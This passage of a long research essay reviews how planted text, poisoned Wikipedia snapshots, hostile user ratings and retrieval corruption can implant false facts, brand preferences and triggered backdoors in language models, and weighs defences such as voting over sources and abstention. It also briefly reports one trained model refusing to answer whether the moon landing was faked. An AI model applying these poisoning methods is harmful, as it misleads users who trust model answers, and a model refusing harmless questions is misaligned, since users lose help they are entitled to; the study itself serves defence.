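The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. With only three pairs of companies, a shift of 2.6 points could easily be due to chance. These figures come from planted text that resembled a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the researchers removed the labels that marked it as a conversation, the largest model's shift fell from 18.2 points to slightly below zero.

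An earlier experiment gave a less reassuring result. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to plant text in pretraining and follow its effects through to a finished chatbot. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. Some of the planted text covered 50 product comparisons, such as HP against Epson printers, and 50 false factual comparisons, such as the claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. After post-training, the models still leaned consistently towards the planted side. It is not clear why this effect lasted when the brand preferences in the later experiment mostly faded, but the two teams used different models, planted text and post-training data.

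Zhang and colleagues also planted three behaviours that depended on a trigger. Writing gibberish and repeating the user's prompt survived post-training, but complying with harmful requests did not. The gibberish behaviour survived even when planted text made up only 0.001% of the tokens. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that another triggered behaviour survived clean post-training and became stronger with model size, the opposite of what happened to the brand preferences.

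Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through realistic post-training. They did train their German-switching model on German questions with English answers, and afterwards the trigger hardly worked.

Post-training may remove a triggered behaviour most easily when it teaches the opposite. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and the English answers taught the model not to reply in German. Ordinary post-training has no examples of what to do after a string that nobody uses, so it may not remove a behaviour such as writing gibberish. This would fit the data-void reading, but there are too few experiments to be confident.

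### Does planted text reach the training data?

In all these experiments, the researchers put the planted text directly into the training data. On the web, text reaches the training data only if a crawler finds the page and the text passes the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this would happen to text in public comments, using pages from Common Crawl and the filters for Dolma 3, a public training collection.

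They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in stored copies of these pages with planted ones. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters then removed most of the pages. Only 28.8% passed the basic rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the check for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality check, which leaves about 5.5%. The whole chain is

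0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of pages. To get 250 documents into the collection, somebody would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

It would probably be harder than that. The 3.4% includes every page with comments, but only about 23% of those pages had a form that people could use without an account. Sites also block or delete spam, which a test on stored pages can't measure. But commercial developers use their own crawlers and filters, and some may let more through.

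The planted comments were also much shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents, so 250 comments would probably have less effect than 250 documents. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or fewer than 10,000 words for 250 of them, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens for 250.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this on pages with planted text, gibberish survived in only 1.2% of them, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore stop nearly all documents like those that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but it is much less useful against a seller who writes in plain English that Ulvexa is safe for children.

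Some text that people see on a web page never enters a training corpus. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no advertiser text in any of them, because advertisements load only after the page opens in a browser. Paying for ordinary web advertising is therefore unlikely to influence what models learn.

### Wikipedia's share of the training data

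Earlier work on how planted text could reach training data concentrated on Wikipedia, which nearly every developer uses. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data in an older collection. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. That is about half the proportion of Common Crawl pages that planted comments could reach if somebody tried every page. The two Wikipedia figures aren't directly comparable, because the second counts a long article and a two-line page as one document each. Repeated copies in the training data can also give each article more influence than its share suggests.

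Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but a false edit can still end up in a model's training data. Many developers download a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals, instead of collecting the live site. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the snapshot process followed a predictable schedule. If somebody made a false edit just before the process reached an article, the edit would stay in that snapshot even if a volunteer removed it from the live page moments later.

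They estimated conservatively that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the English Wikipedia in this way. Since Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the older collection, Zhang and colleagues concluded that an attacker could reach about 0.27% of the data, nearly three times as much as they had planted in their own experiments. In Dolma 3, the same 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents would be only about 0.004% of the collection, but that is still more than 400,000 of its 10 billion documents.

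Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about the problem and proposed that it either copy articles in a random order or hold back recent edits long enough for trusted editors to undo the bad ones. When they wrote in 2023, they knew of no real attack of this kind on a large training set.

A delay helps only if somebody notices the edit. An attacker doesn't need to time a false statement carefully on an article that nobody watches, because it will still be there when the next snapshot is made. Some of Zhemao's invented Russian history stayed on the Chinese Wikipedia for years, long enough to appear in many snapshots. Graf and colleagues expect planted text to be a bigger problem in languages with less writing online, and Waight and colleagues expect much the same of text from institutions.

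## Does the weakness extend from facts to opinions and conduct?

A search engine lists the seller's pages about Ulvexa, and the parent decides what to do. A chatbot can also recommend the supplement, and one with access to an online shop can order it. The seller could therefore try to influence a factual answer (whether Ulvexa contains caffeine), an evaluation (whether it suits children) or a decision based on either (whether to buy it).

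A model's factual claims, opinions and conduct don't have to change together. It could repeat a false fact but not use it when choosing a product, or come to favour a product without having learned anything false about it.

### From a false fact to a decision

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested how far a planted fact affects decisions that depend on it. They gave eight models further training on short statements that named the wrong capital for some countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained matched copies of each model on the same number of true statements.

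To check the fact directly, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the true capital and the planted one. After 1,000 false statements per country, the planted capital had the higher probability in 95.8% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model.

They then used the models in a guessing game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the planted one. A simple program sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. The program always uses the same rule, so its pick can change only if the model's answers change. The training text never mentioned the game.

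The table shows five of the eight models. In the last two columns, the first figure comes from the copy with truthful training and the second from the copy with false training.

| Model | Planted capital wins direct comparison | Planted city picked in game | True capital picked in game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
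| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

Across all eight models, planted picks rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The smallest model favoured the planted capital in 94.5% of cases even when all eight cities were candidates. But when a yes-or-no question put the two capitals in different groups, its answer favoured the planted one only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for models with truthful training. The game reduced the effect further, because the program can correct for one wrong answer out of seven.

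So a seller who plants a false fact may gain far fewer sales than the model's direct answers suggest. But training on false facts also caused mistakes that nobody had planted. Gemma picked the true capital 26.4 points less often, but picked the planted one only 10.3 points more often. The rest of its new errors were other cities, which the program can pick when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the planted one. A contributor can't steer these errors, but they still leave the user with a wrong decision.

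False training can change a model's decisions even when the model still passes a direct check of the fact. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital on the direct check in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed the pick from the true capital to the planted one.

Training a model on the correct fact did not always fix the decisions that depended on it. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on text in which every true statement about the chosen capitals had been replaced with a false one, then trained it on the true statements. Afterward, the model chose the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than chance. A model that had never been trained on the false statements scored 88.4% after the same correction. Hardly any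 of the wrong picks were the planted city, so the model had not kept the false belief. Its answers to the yes-or-no questions had instead become almost random. This result comes from three training runs of one small model. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, the model recovered most of its accuracy after correction.

A model may be more likely to use a planted fact when it writes out its steps. The researchers asked three models trained on false capitals for the currency or continent of a country's capital. When the models had to name the capital first, they gave the planted city's currency or continent in 63 of 231 answers. When they gave only the final answer, this happened once. If larger models behave the same way, those that reason at length before acting may be more vulnerable to planted facts than the game suggests.

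National capitals are almost the opposite of a data void, and the added text also contained 465 true statements per country. A false claim about an unknown supplement might therefore have more effect on decisions. But false statements made up about 35% of the added text in the experiments with the two smallest models, far more than in ordinary pretraining.

The training text also used only five sentence patterns. Slocum and colleagues, who used many kinds of document and a much larger model, found that planted facts did carry over to practical tasks. The gap between a model's answers and its decisions may therefore be narrower when a contributor writes varied and detailed material.

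### A story that outlasts its number

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a false claim made in Facebook posts during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

The researchers trained copies of a small model on the false posts, corrected versions, or neutral text, with three training runs for each. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training text. The researchers then asked each copy for 12 summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

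| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the 12 requests did not mention arson, and they produced 13 of the 15 false assertions. A user could therefore get the story without asking about it. The three runs on false posts produced two, five and eight false answers out of 12, so the true rate is uncertain.

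Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure of 183 people arrested for arson. Others gave 13 or 133. Searching the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false ones.

To find out which part of the posts caused models to learn the story, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately. When the passages described arrests for arson, 58.3% of the models' answers included the claim that people were arrested for arson, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. When the passages described charges instead, none of the answers included that claim, even when the number was 183. Each percentage comes from only 12 answers, but the difference appeared in every run. An advocate could get every number right and still give a model a false account of what happened.

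The researchers also tested decisions that depended on the number. They asked how many people police had charged with lighting fires and checked whether each reply exceeded 50 or 100. The true figure exceeds neither. As training continued, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 of 48, but wrong results rose from 78 to 86 of 96. Many replies had changed from 183 to 133, which is still far too high. Models trained on neutral text also got 68 of 96 wrong, so the false posts explain only part of the errors.

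There is little sign that the story changed the models' advice. The models trained on false posts based a recommendation on invented arrests in only one answer, and models trained on the other texts also based recommendations on invented claims. When a prompt explained the correct legal categories, the arrest claim no longer appeared in any of the 12 answers the researchers checked. A model that searches the web might benefit in the same way if somebody had published a police statement and the model found it.

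### Evaluations without a false fact

Checking a model for false facts would not detect the influence of a writer like the grower, who states nothing false but leaves out unfavourable trials. Opinions also can't be checked against a reference work such as an atlas.

The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded in post-training. The strongest evidence that opinions can survive post-training comes from Waight and colleagues, who found that commercial models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The difference extended to questions about Russia and North Korea, where a language model rated the Chinese answer more favourable than the English one in 53.5% to 77.8% of pairs, depending on which model wrote the answers. Questions about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

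A favourable attitude to one government may spread to others that resemble it. A simpler explanation is that Chinese media also write favourably about Russia and North Korea. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations or show how many articles were needed to produce the effect.

### Can one user's ratings change everyone's answers?

Contributors can also influence a model by rating its replies. Companies collect ratings from ordinary users and may use them in later training. People have often assumed that this is safe because each user's ratings are a tiny part of the total and users can't write the replies they rate.

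Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *LLM Hypnosis*. They simulated a user who prompts a model so that it sometimes produces a chosen falsehood, then rates the false replies highly. In the main experiments, they trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 rated replies, 200 from this user and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback.

One falsehood was that an African animal called a wag exists. Given a choice between this statement and its denial, the original model chose the falsehood 5% of the time. After training on the ratings, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the user had worded the prompts. But when the researchers asked what a wag is, the model did not repeat the falsehood. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were hostile, it repeated it in only 16% of answers.

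Two ways of testing the same fact again gave different results, and the open-ended question is much closer to what a real user would ask. The invented animal is a good example of a data void, yet even a modest effect required a very large number of ratings.

Conduct was easier to change than facts. The researchers also rewarded code that skips a security check when it connects to a website. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were hostile, the trained model wrote code with this flaw in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that a model can already write both kinds of code, so the ratings only need to change which kind it tends to write, whereas a new fact has to displace what the model has learned. If they are right, ratings may influence recommendations and habits more easily than facts.

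Ordinary ratings did little to dilute the hostile ones. In a test with false financial headlines, 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. According to the researchers, most ordinary feedback concerns other subjects, so it does not counter the attack. The hostile user supplied about 1% of all the ratings but nearly all of those about that headline.

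The experiments are weaker evidence about commercial chatbots because they used small models and simulated users. A company may discard suspicious ratings or limit how many each person can give, and a commercial service collects far more than 10,000 ratings. The training method also mattered. With a second method, the effect on forced choices was only about 11%, although Hillel and colleagues call the two results comparable.

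### How many people answer each question?

Researchers and developers also recruit people to say how models should behave. Participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) chose subjects to discuss with language models and rated the replies. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) had people from 19 countries rank replies to prepared questions about contested matters. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the criteria those participants wrote and rated.

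These exercises each involved at least a thousand people, but far fewer considered any particular question.

| Exercise | Participants | Material | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 | 8,011 conversations | Usually one |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 | 275 statements | At most about 139 on average |
| Hitzig and colleagues | About 1,000 | 986 questions | 16.7 on average |

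In the first exercise, participants rated replies only to their own prompts. A computer analysis sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics, such as abortion and climate change, and the other 30% fit none of them. Even a question as familiar as "Does God exist?" formed a group of just 14 people, seven religious and seven not. *PRISM-X* (2026) reuses the same collection because few others have the features needed to study individual preferences.

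Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of 10 to 100 people, with each panel choosing one language model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the wider population rated lower.

A few votes can also decide which principles a model receives. Huang and colleagues divided their participants into two groups with different opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

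score = *P*(agree in group A) × *P*(agree in group B)

Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. Suppose 85% of group A agree with a statement and only ten people in group B have voted on it. If nine of the ten agree, the score is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 and the statement is included. If one of those nine switches to disagreeing, the score falls to 0.68 and the statement is excluded. The formula makes it hard for a small faction to add a principle that others dislike, but easier to block one.

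The resulting principles did affect conduct. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the first explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the second refused to answer. The first also showed less social bias on a standard test. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

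In the exercise that Hitzig and colleagues describe, participants could add their own criteria for a good reply, but nobody else saw or rated them. When scoring a reply, the researchers weighted each criterion by

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

A criterion rated only by its author, who gave it a 10, therefore counts as much as one that 16 people gave an average of 5, since 10 × 1 = 5 × 2. One question concerned the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Few of the 17 or so people who considered it probably knew much about the subject, and one confident participant could have greatly affected the score.

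Still, having few raters on a question doesn't automatically let a faction control the result. If researchers assign questions at random, a group that makes up 1% of the panel will make up, on average, about 1% of the raters on a question. It may be overrepresented on a few questions, but it can't choose which, so small numbers of raters mostly produce noise. But users of a commercial chatbot choose their own questions, so a hundred of them could all rate answers about one obscure subject.

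Some evidence also suggests that small groups can represent wider views. Hitzig and colleagues tested their scores on new replies and found that people preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This included people who had not taken part before. The result is useful but modest, and an average over 140 questions could hide unusual results on a few of them.

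These numbers matter to users only if a developer acts on them. Participants' answers suggested changes to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes and rejected or postponed others. The review limits the power of any small group of participants, but it leaves the final choice to the company's staff, who are also a small group.

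### The missing experiments

Evidence about decisions comes from small models. The largest in Tian and Rizoiu's game has 48 billion weights but uses only 3 billion at a time, and nobody was using it to spend money or choose a treatment. The audits of commercial chatbots mostly recorded the chatbots' answers or recommendations, not what an agent did next.

There is even less evidence about values. Hillel and colleagues planted only facts and a coding habit. Huang and colleagues changed a model's principles openly, with the developer's help, so their result doesn't show that outsiders could do the same by publishing text. In a closer test, researchers would plant essays defending one side of an ethical question that few people have discussed, such as who should own the seeds of a rare medicinal herb, and an equal number defending one side of a famous dispute. They could then compare the model's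 stated opinion, its advice to a farmer, and its choices when it buys the seeds itself.

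## What protects an answer when there is nothing to check it against?

Someone who doubts a claim usually looks for a second source, and several defences for web-searching models automate this. Suppose a model finds five pages about a supplement, works out an answer from each separately, and keeps the most common one. If the seller wrote one of the pages, the correct answer wins four to one. If the seller wrote three, the false answer wins three to two. If the search finds only the seller's page, voting offers no protection because the model has no other answers to compare.

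A vote also depends on the pages being independent. Four websites that copied the same mistaken article in good faith will outvote a fifth whose author checked the facts. In a data void, one person may have written all the pages.

### What a vote can guarantee

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first defence of this kind with a mathematical guarantee for free-form answers. The method, RobustRAG, has the model answer the question from each retrieved page separately, or reply "I don't know" if the page has nothing relevant. A planted page can then affect only one of these answers. A program counts how many answers contain each keyword and drops the rare keywords. The model writes its final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the pages again.

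For questions with short answers, a keyword has to appear in at least this many of them:

threshold = min(0.2 × *n*, 3)

Here *n* is the number of pages that produced an answer other than "I don't know". If ten pages did, the threshold is 2, and the program discards a word that comes only from one planted page. The threshold falls with *n* so that the program doesn't discard every keyword when few pages are useful. But when *n* is five or less, the threshold is 1 or less, so the program keeps every word. If a search for Ulvexa returns nine irrelevant pages and the seller's page, the model writes its final answer from the seller's keywords alone.

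The guarantee is easiest to see with multiple-choice questions, where RobustRAG counts one vote per page. Suppose the search returns ten pages, one of them planted. If the nine genuine pages split six to three, the planted page can only make it six to four, whatever its author writes. If they split five to four, the planted page can force a tie, and the guarantee no longer holds. In general, the guarantee requires the leading answer among the genuine pages to be ahead by more votes than there are planted pages.

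Xiang and colleagues' defence guaranteed correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions when one page in ten was planted, depending on the model and the question set. It did better against the attacks they tried, which succeeded on short-answer questions up to 97% of the time without the defence and at most 15% with it. With five planted pages among ten, the guaranteed share fell to zero.

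Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the problem makes sense only if useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise "even humans cannot provide an accurate response" from the retrieved pages alone. They think a small number of planted pages is realistic for web search because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. That assumption is reasonable for most searches, but not for searches that fall into a data void.

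Later methods depend on similar assumptions. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer from each page separately and uses a second program to find answers that contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of pages with no contradictions, and if two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked pages. With one planted page at the top of ten results, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 76% to 70% with the defence and from 77% to 49% without it. The paper's main theorem covers cases where at most a fifth of the pages are malicious. If the second program never made a mistake about contradictions, the method would work as long as fewer than half the pages were malicious.

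This rule could favour the seller in a data void. Three consistent pages by the seller form a larger set than one page by an honest botanist. If each has only one page, the rule picks the higher-ranked one. Shen and colleagues treat search rank as a sign of reliability because search companies have spent decades fighting manipulation, but a high rank means much less when a page has hardly any competitors. They also describe a version that gives higher-ranked pages more weight, and note that on niche queries the top results may hold most of that weight.

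Two newer methods also rely on most pages being honest. *RAGSentinel* (2026) estimates the "benign majority consensus" among the retrieved documents, and the default tests in *PRA-RAG* (2026) include one planted text among eight.

Another approach is to remove suspicious pages before the model reads them. Guerra and colleagues expect this to work poorly too, because a page written for a data void can look like any other page. It doesn't need hidden instructions or repeated keywords.

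### Can a model learn to decline?

A model could decline to answer when there is too little evidence. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this in a small pilot that gave two models reference material covering only some parts of a three-part question. For example, a student might ask about a degree, an English test and a grade average when the material covers only the first two.

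Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to point out anything it did not cover. The rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. Llama also left out 7% of the parts that the material did cover, while Claude left out none. These figures depend partly on the model that scored the answers. With a stricter scoring model, the rates of unsupported claims fell from 85% to 2% for Claude and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

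The pilot had only 30 cases, and it tested what happens when material is missing, not when it is false. A chatbot that finds the seller's page has an answer, which may be false. The added sentence could even help the seller, because a model that keeps strictly to the page can't mention from its own knowledge that new supplements often lack safety trials.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, directly tested how false material affects three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion weights. He gave them five passages for each question. In one test, none of the passages contained the answer. In another, four were irrelevant and the fifth supported a wrong answer. For example, in a passage about the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", he replaced the name Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. The second test resembles a data void in which a search finds one planted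 page.

When Setiawan told the models to decline if the passages were insufficient, they answered at most 1% of the questions with no relevant passage but 41.6% of those with a false one. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the planted name. Setiawan thinks the instruction makes a model check whether it has enough information but not whether it is correct.

He then compared several ways of making the models more careful.

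| Method | Answered despite the false passage | Declined a question it could answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to decline | 58.2% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to decline | 41.6% | 0% by definition |
| Instruction plus step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Comparison with the model's memory | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Comparison of the passages with the model's memory | 14.0% | 31.0% |

The last column covers questions the model answered correctly when given good passages and the basic instruction. In the fourth method, the model answers once from the passages and once from memory, and declines if the answers differ. The fifth uses a separate program to check whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory. Both methods made the models much safer, but also made them decline between a third and a half of the questions they could have answered correctly.

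These comparisons would probably do nothing for Ulvexa, because both methods accept the answer from the passages when the model can't answer from memory or isn't confident. On a set of harder questions, for example, the smallest model Setiawan tested declined to answer from memory 95% of the time, and comparing the two answers reduced its answers to misleading questions only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

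Setiawan did not test larger models, which may do better. But recalling more training data doesn't help with a name that somebody invented last week. Declining to answer unless at least two independent sources support the answer would suit this case better, but neither Setiawan nor Mohammadi tested that rule.

### Telling the reader that there is only one source

A chatbot could also give the answer and warn that it comes from a single source. Guerra and colleagues think such a warning may be the best signal available, since a model often can't disprove an invented story unless the story contradicts a well-known fact.

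In the experiment, only about a quarter of the answers that used a planted page included a warning, and the rate varied with the model and the question. ChatGPT warned about the page in 7 of 13 answers to sceptical questions, while Gemini did so in 1 of 18 answers to neutral ones. These numbers are small, but they show that some chatbots can already produce such warnings without any special design.

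Users can do a little to protect themselves. When the researchers asked the chatbots to prioritise newer discussions of an emerging topic, the planted page appeared in 34% of responses, compared with 31% for neutral questions. The researchers advise users to ask short, sceptical questions and not to invite a broader search.

Guerra and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that general warnings have weak effects and that people stop noticing them. A specific warning might work better. "AI can make mistakes" applies to every answer, but a note that all three links lead to the same company would give the parent a reason to doubt this one. Guerra and colleagues did not test different wordings, so this is only a guess.

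The chatbot would have to know that one company owns all three sites to write that note. If it only counted web addresses, it would treat the seller as three sources. Identical text or shared contact details could reveal the connection, but the seller can easily have a language model rewrite each page and use a different name on each site.

A model can give a confident answer based on a cautious page. In Mohammadi's pilot, a model that read that "many job sites prohibit bots" simply answered "no" to a question about using one. Under the stricter scoring, 17% of the covered parts for Claude and 19% for Llama contained strengthened or added claims, even though the models had been instructed to keep to the material. If a botanist writes that a plant "may" be safe, a chatbot could therefore present her as more certain than she is.

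### Can a source's record replace a second source?

If only one page covers a subject, its publisher's record on other subjects is still some evidence of whether the page is accurate. A health agency that has been right about a thousand medicines is probably right about the next one, but a seller with a new website has no such record.

But people can take advantage of a reputation that others built. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, planted pages did best on an established website. According to its current spam policies, Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its site. That is often sensible, but it gives advertisers a reason to place pages on trusted sites. Google's examples of spam include a medical site that hosts a low-quality page about the "best casinos" and a seller of medical products who buys a web address that once belonged to a medical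 charity.

Google has had a policy against the first practice since 2024, but in August 2026 it changed how it enforces it in Europe. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) followed discussions with the European Commission about the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms. Since 30 August, penalties that Google's reviewers impose under this policy affect results only for people outside the European Economic Area. Inside it, Google may instead rank the offending section separately from the rest of the site.

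Ranking a page separately from its host site removes the reputation it borrowed, which should be enough on a competitive subject such as casinos. In a data void, the page may still rank first because no other page can outrank it. Google warned that applying the EU law too broadly could prevent it from dealing with real threats to its results.

Google's spam policies, which also cover its AI answers, list practices a seller might use to look like several sources, such as creating multiple sites to hide mass-produced content or copying an article with a few words changed. But a single original page on the seller's own site doesn't clearly match any listed practice. Google could still act under its general definition of spam, which includes techniques for deceiving users, but it would first have to work out that the page is false.

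Google also checks its AI answers against the pages they link to, according to the description of its *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. This can catch an answer that misstates a page, but not one that accurately repeats a page's false claims.

There is less public evidence about other companies. *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* reports that Lily Ray, a search consultant, suspected in May 2026 that both ChatGPT and Google were quietly removing some material. An outsider's impression doesn't show what the companies changed or whether the changes affect rarely discussed topics.

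### Filtering training text by origin

Developers can exclude websites they distrust from training data. The filters for Dolma 3, the public training dataset that Graf and colleagues studied, include lists of blocked web addresses. Blocking works best against a publisher that keeps its text on its own sites.

The planted comments in their experiment were on other people's pages. A developer who blocked every site where strangers can comment would lose many useful pages. The other filters hardly distinguished between planted and ordinary comments. Once the software had extracted the text, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. A filter that removed duplicate documents made no difference.

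Copying also weakens the defence of blocking publishers. Chinese state news and the Pravda network's claims both spread to many other sites, and a block on the original publishers would not cover those sites.

A stricter developer could accept text only from approved publishers. That would exclude the seller, but also the botanist's website and every other small publisher the company hadn't reviewed.

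### Writing the missing pages

Publishing reliable pages can close a data void, while the other remedies try to limit its harm. The first few pages should matter most. If the reliable pages agree, two are enough to outweigh one planted page, and four to outweigh three. On a subject that already has a thousand reliable pages, two more would change almost nothing.

Reliable pages also make voting-based defences more useful. When Xiang and colleagues increased the number of retrieved pages from 2 to 20, both ordinary and guaranteed accuracy improved. The gains were smaller after the tenth page because lower-ranked pages usually added less information.

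A model can often use a good page even when the other search results are poor. In another test, Setiawan replaced two of five good passages with irrelevant ones. When the models had no instruction to decline, the share of their answers that exactly matched the correct one fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%. But he did not mix correct passages with false ones, so the test doesn't show how often a model would follow one accurate page over a planted one.

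People who write honest pages also have to get them into the search results. A botanist who publishes on a new website and does nothing else may go unnoticed, like the low-visibility pages in Guerra and colleagues' experiment. She could submit her pages to Google or ask a university or botanical garden to host them. Having such a host would also help readers judge her record.

Training a model on a few pages is probably not enough to teach it a true fact about an obscure subject. That may take thousands of documents, as the false facts in Slocum and colleagues' experiments did. A developer could fill a gap by adding documents itself, but it would have to find the gap and decide which source to trust.

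Timing is a problem on both routes, because nobody can write about Ulvexa before the seller invents the name. A complete official list can solve this. If a country requires every medicine to be on a public register, a chatbot can check the register, and a missing name is useful evidence even if nobody has written about it. The same method would work for members of a legislature or licensed doctors, but not for rumours, or for supplements in a country that doesn't require sellers to register them.

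### What the remedies cost honest sources

A rule against answering from a single source protects readers from unreliable sources, but it can also hide accurate ones. Suppose 100 subjects each have one source, and 90 of those sources are honest and accurate. A chatbot that declines whenever it finds only one source will avoid 10 false answers and withhold 90 true ones. If it answers with a warning instead, readers get the 90 true answers but also the 10 false ones.

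The balance between answering and declining depends on what people ask and how high the stakes are. Most data voids attract almost no searches, but promoters work hard to send people to the ones they have filled. Even if only 10% of the sources are false, half of the questions could be about topics those sources cover. Declining seems sensible when a parent asks whether an unknown supplement is safe for a child, but excessive when somebody asks what a village council decided about a footpath.

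A rule that requires two sources would particularly hurt local reporters. A reporter may be the only person who attended a council meeting and wrote about it. If chatbots ignore the article until another outlet confirms it, they may never use it, because no other outlet has a reason to send anyone. A careless version of the rule would also accept a second article that merely repeats the first and adds no evidence.

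Small languages have fewer pages on almost everything, so the same rule would exclude more of what their speakers write. A model could check a Gaelic page about world politics against English ones, but it couldn't do that for a Gaelic account of a local custom. It might then use an outsider's brief English description instead because two travel sites repeat it.

Guerra and colleagues raise this drawback in their conclusion, where they call for clearer signs of uncertainty that do not dismiss "legitimate but underrepresented content". Their experiment used only false pages, so it doesn't show how often a stricter chatbot would reject true ones. Researchers could measure this by adding true pages about equally obscure subjects and counting how many the chatbot ignores or labels as doubtful.

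Limits on each contributor can also hurt honest people more than dishonest ones. In the earlier example, other people had written 40 documents on a rarely discussed subject. With a limit of 4 documents per contributor, a botanist who writes under her own name can supply 4 of 44 documents, or about 9%, while a seller who poses as ten people can supply 40 of 80, or 50%.

Checking identities would make this trick harder, but it would also exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee who reports that a product is unsafe. It would favour contributors with an institution to vouch for them over someone like a retired botanist who has forty years of field notes but only her own website.
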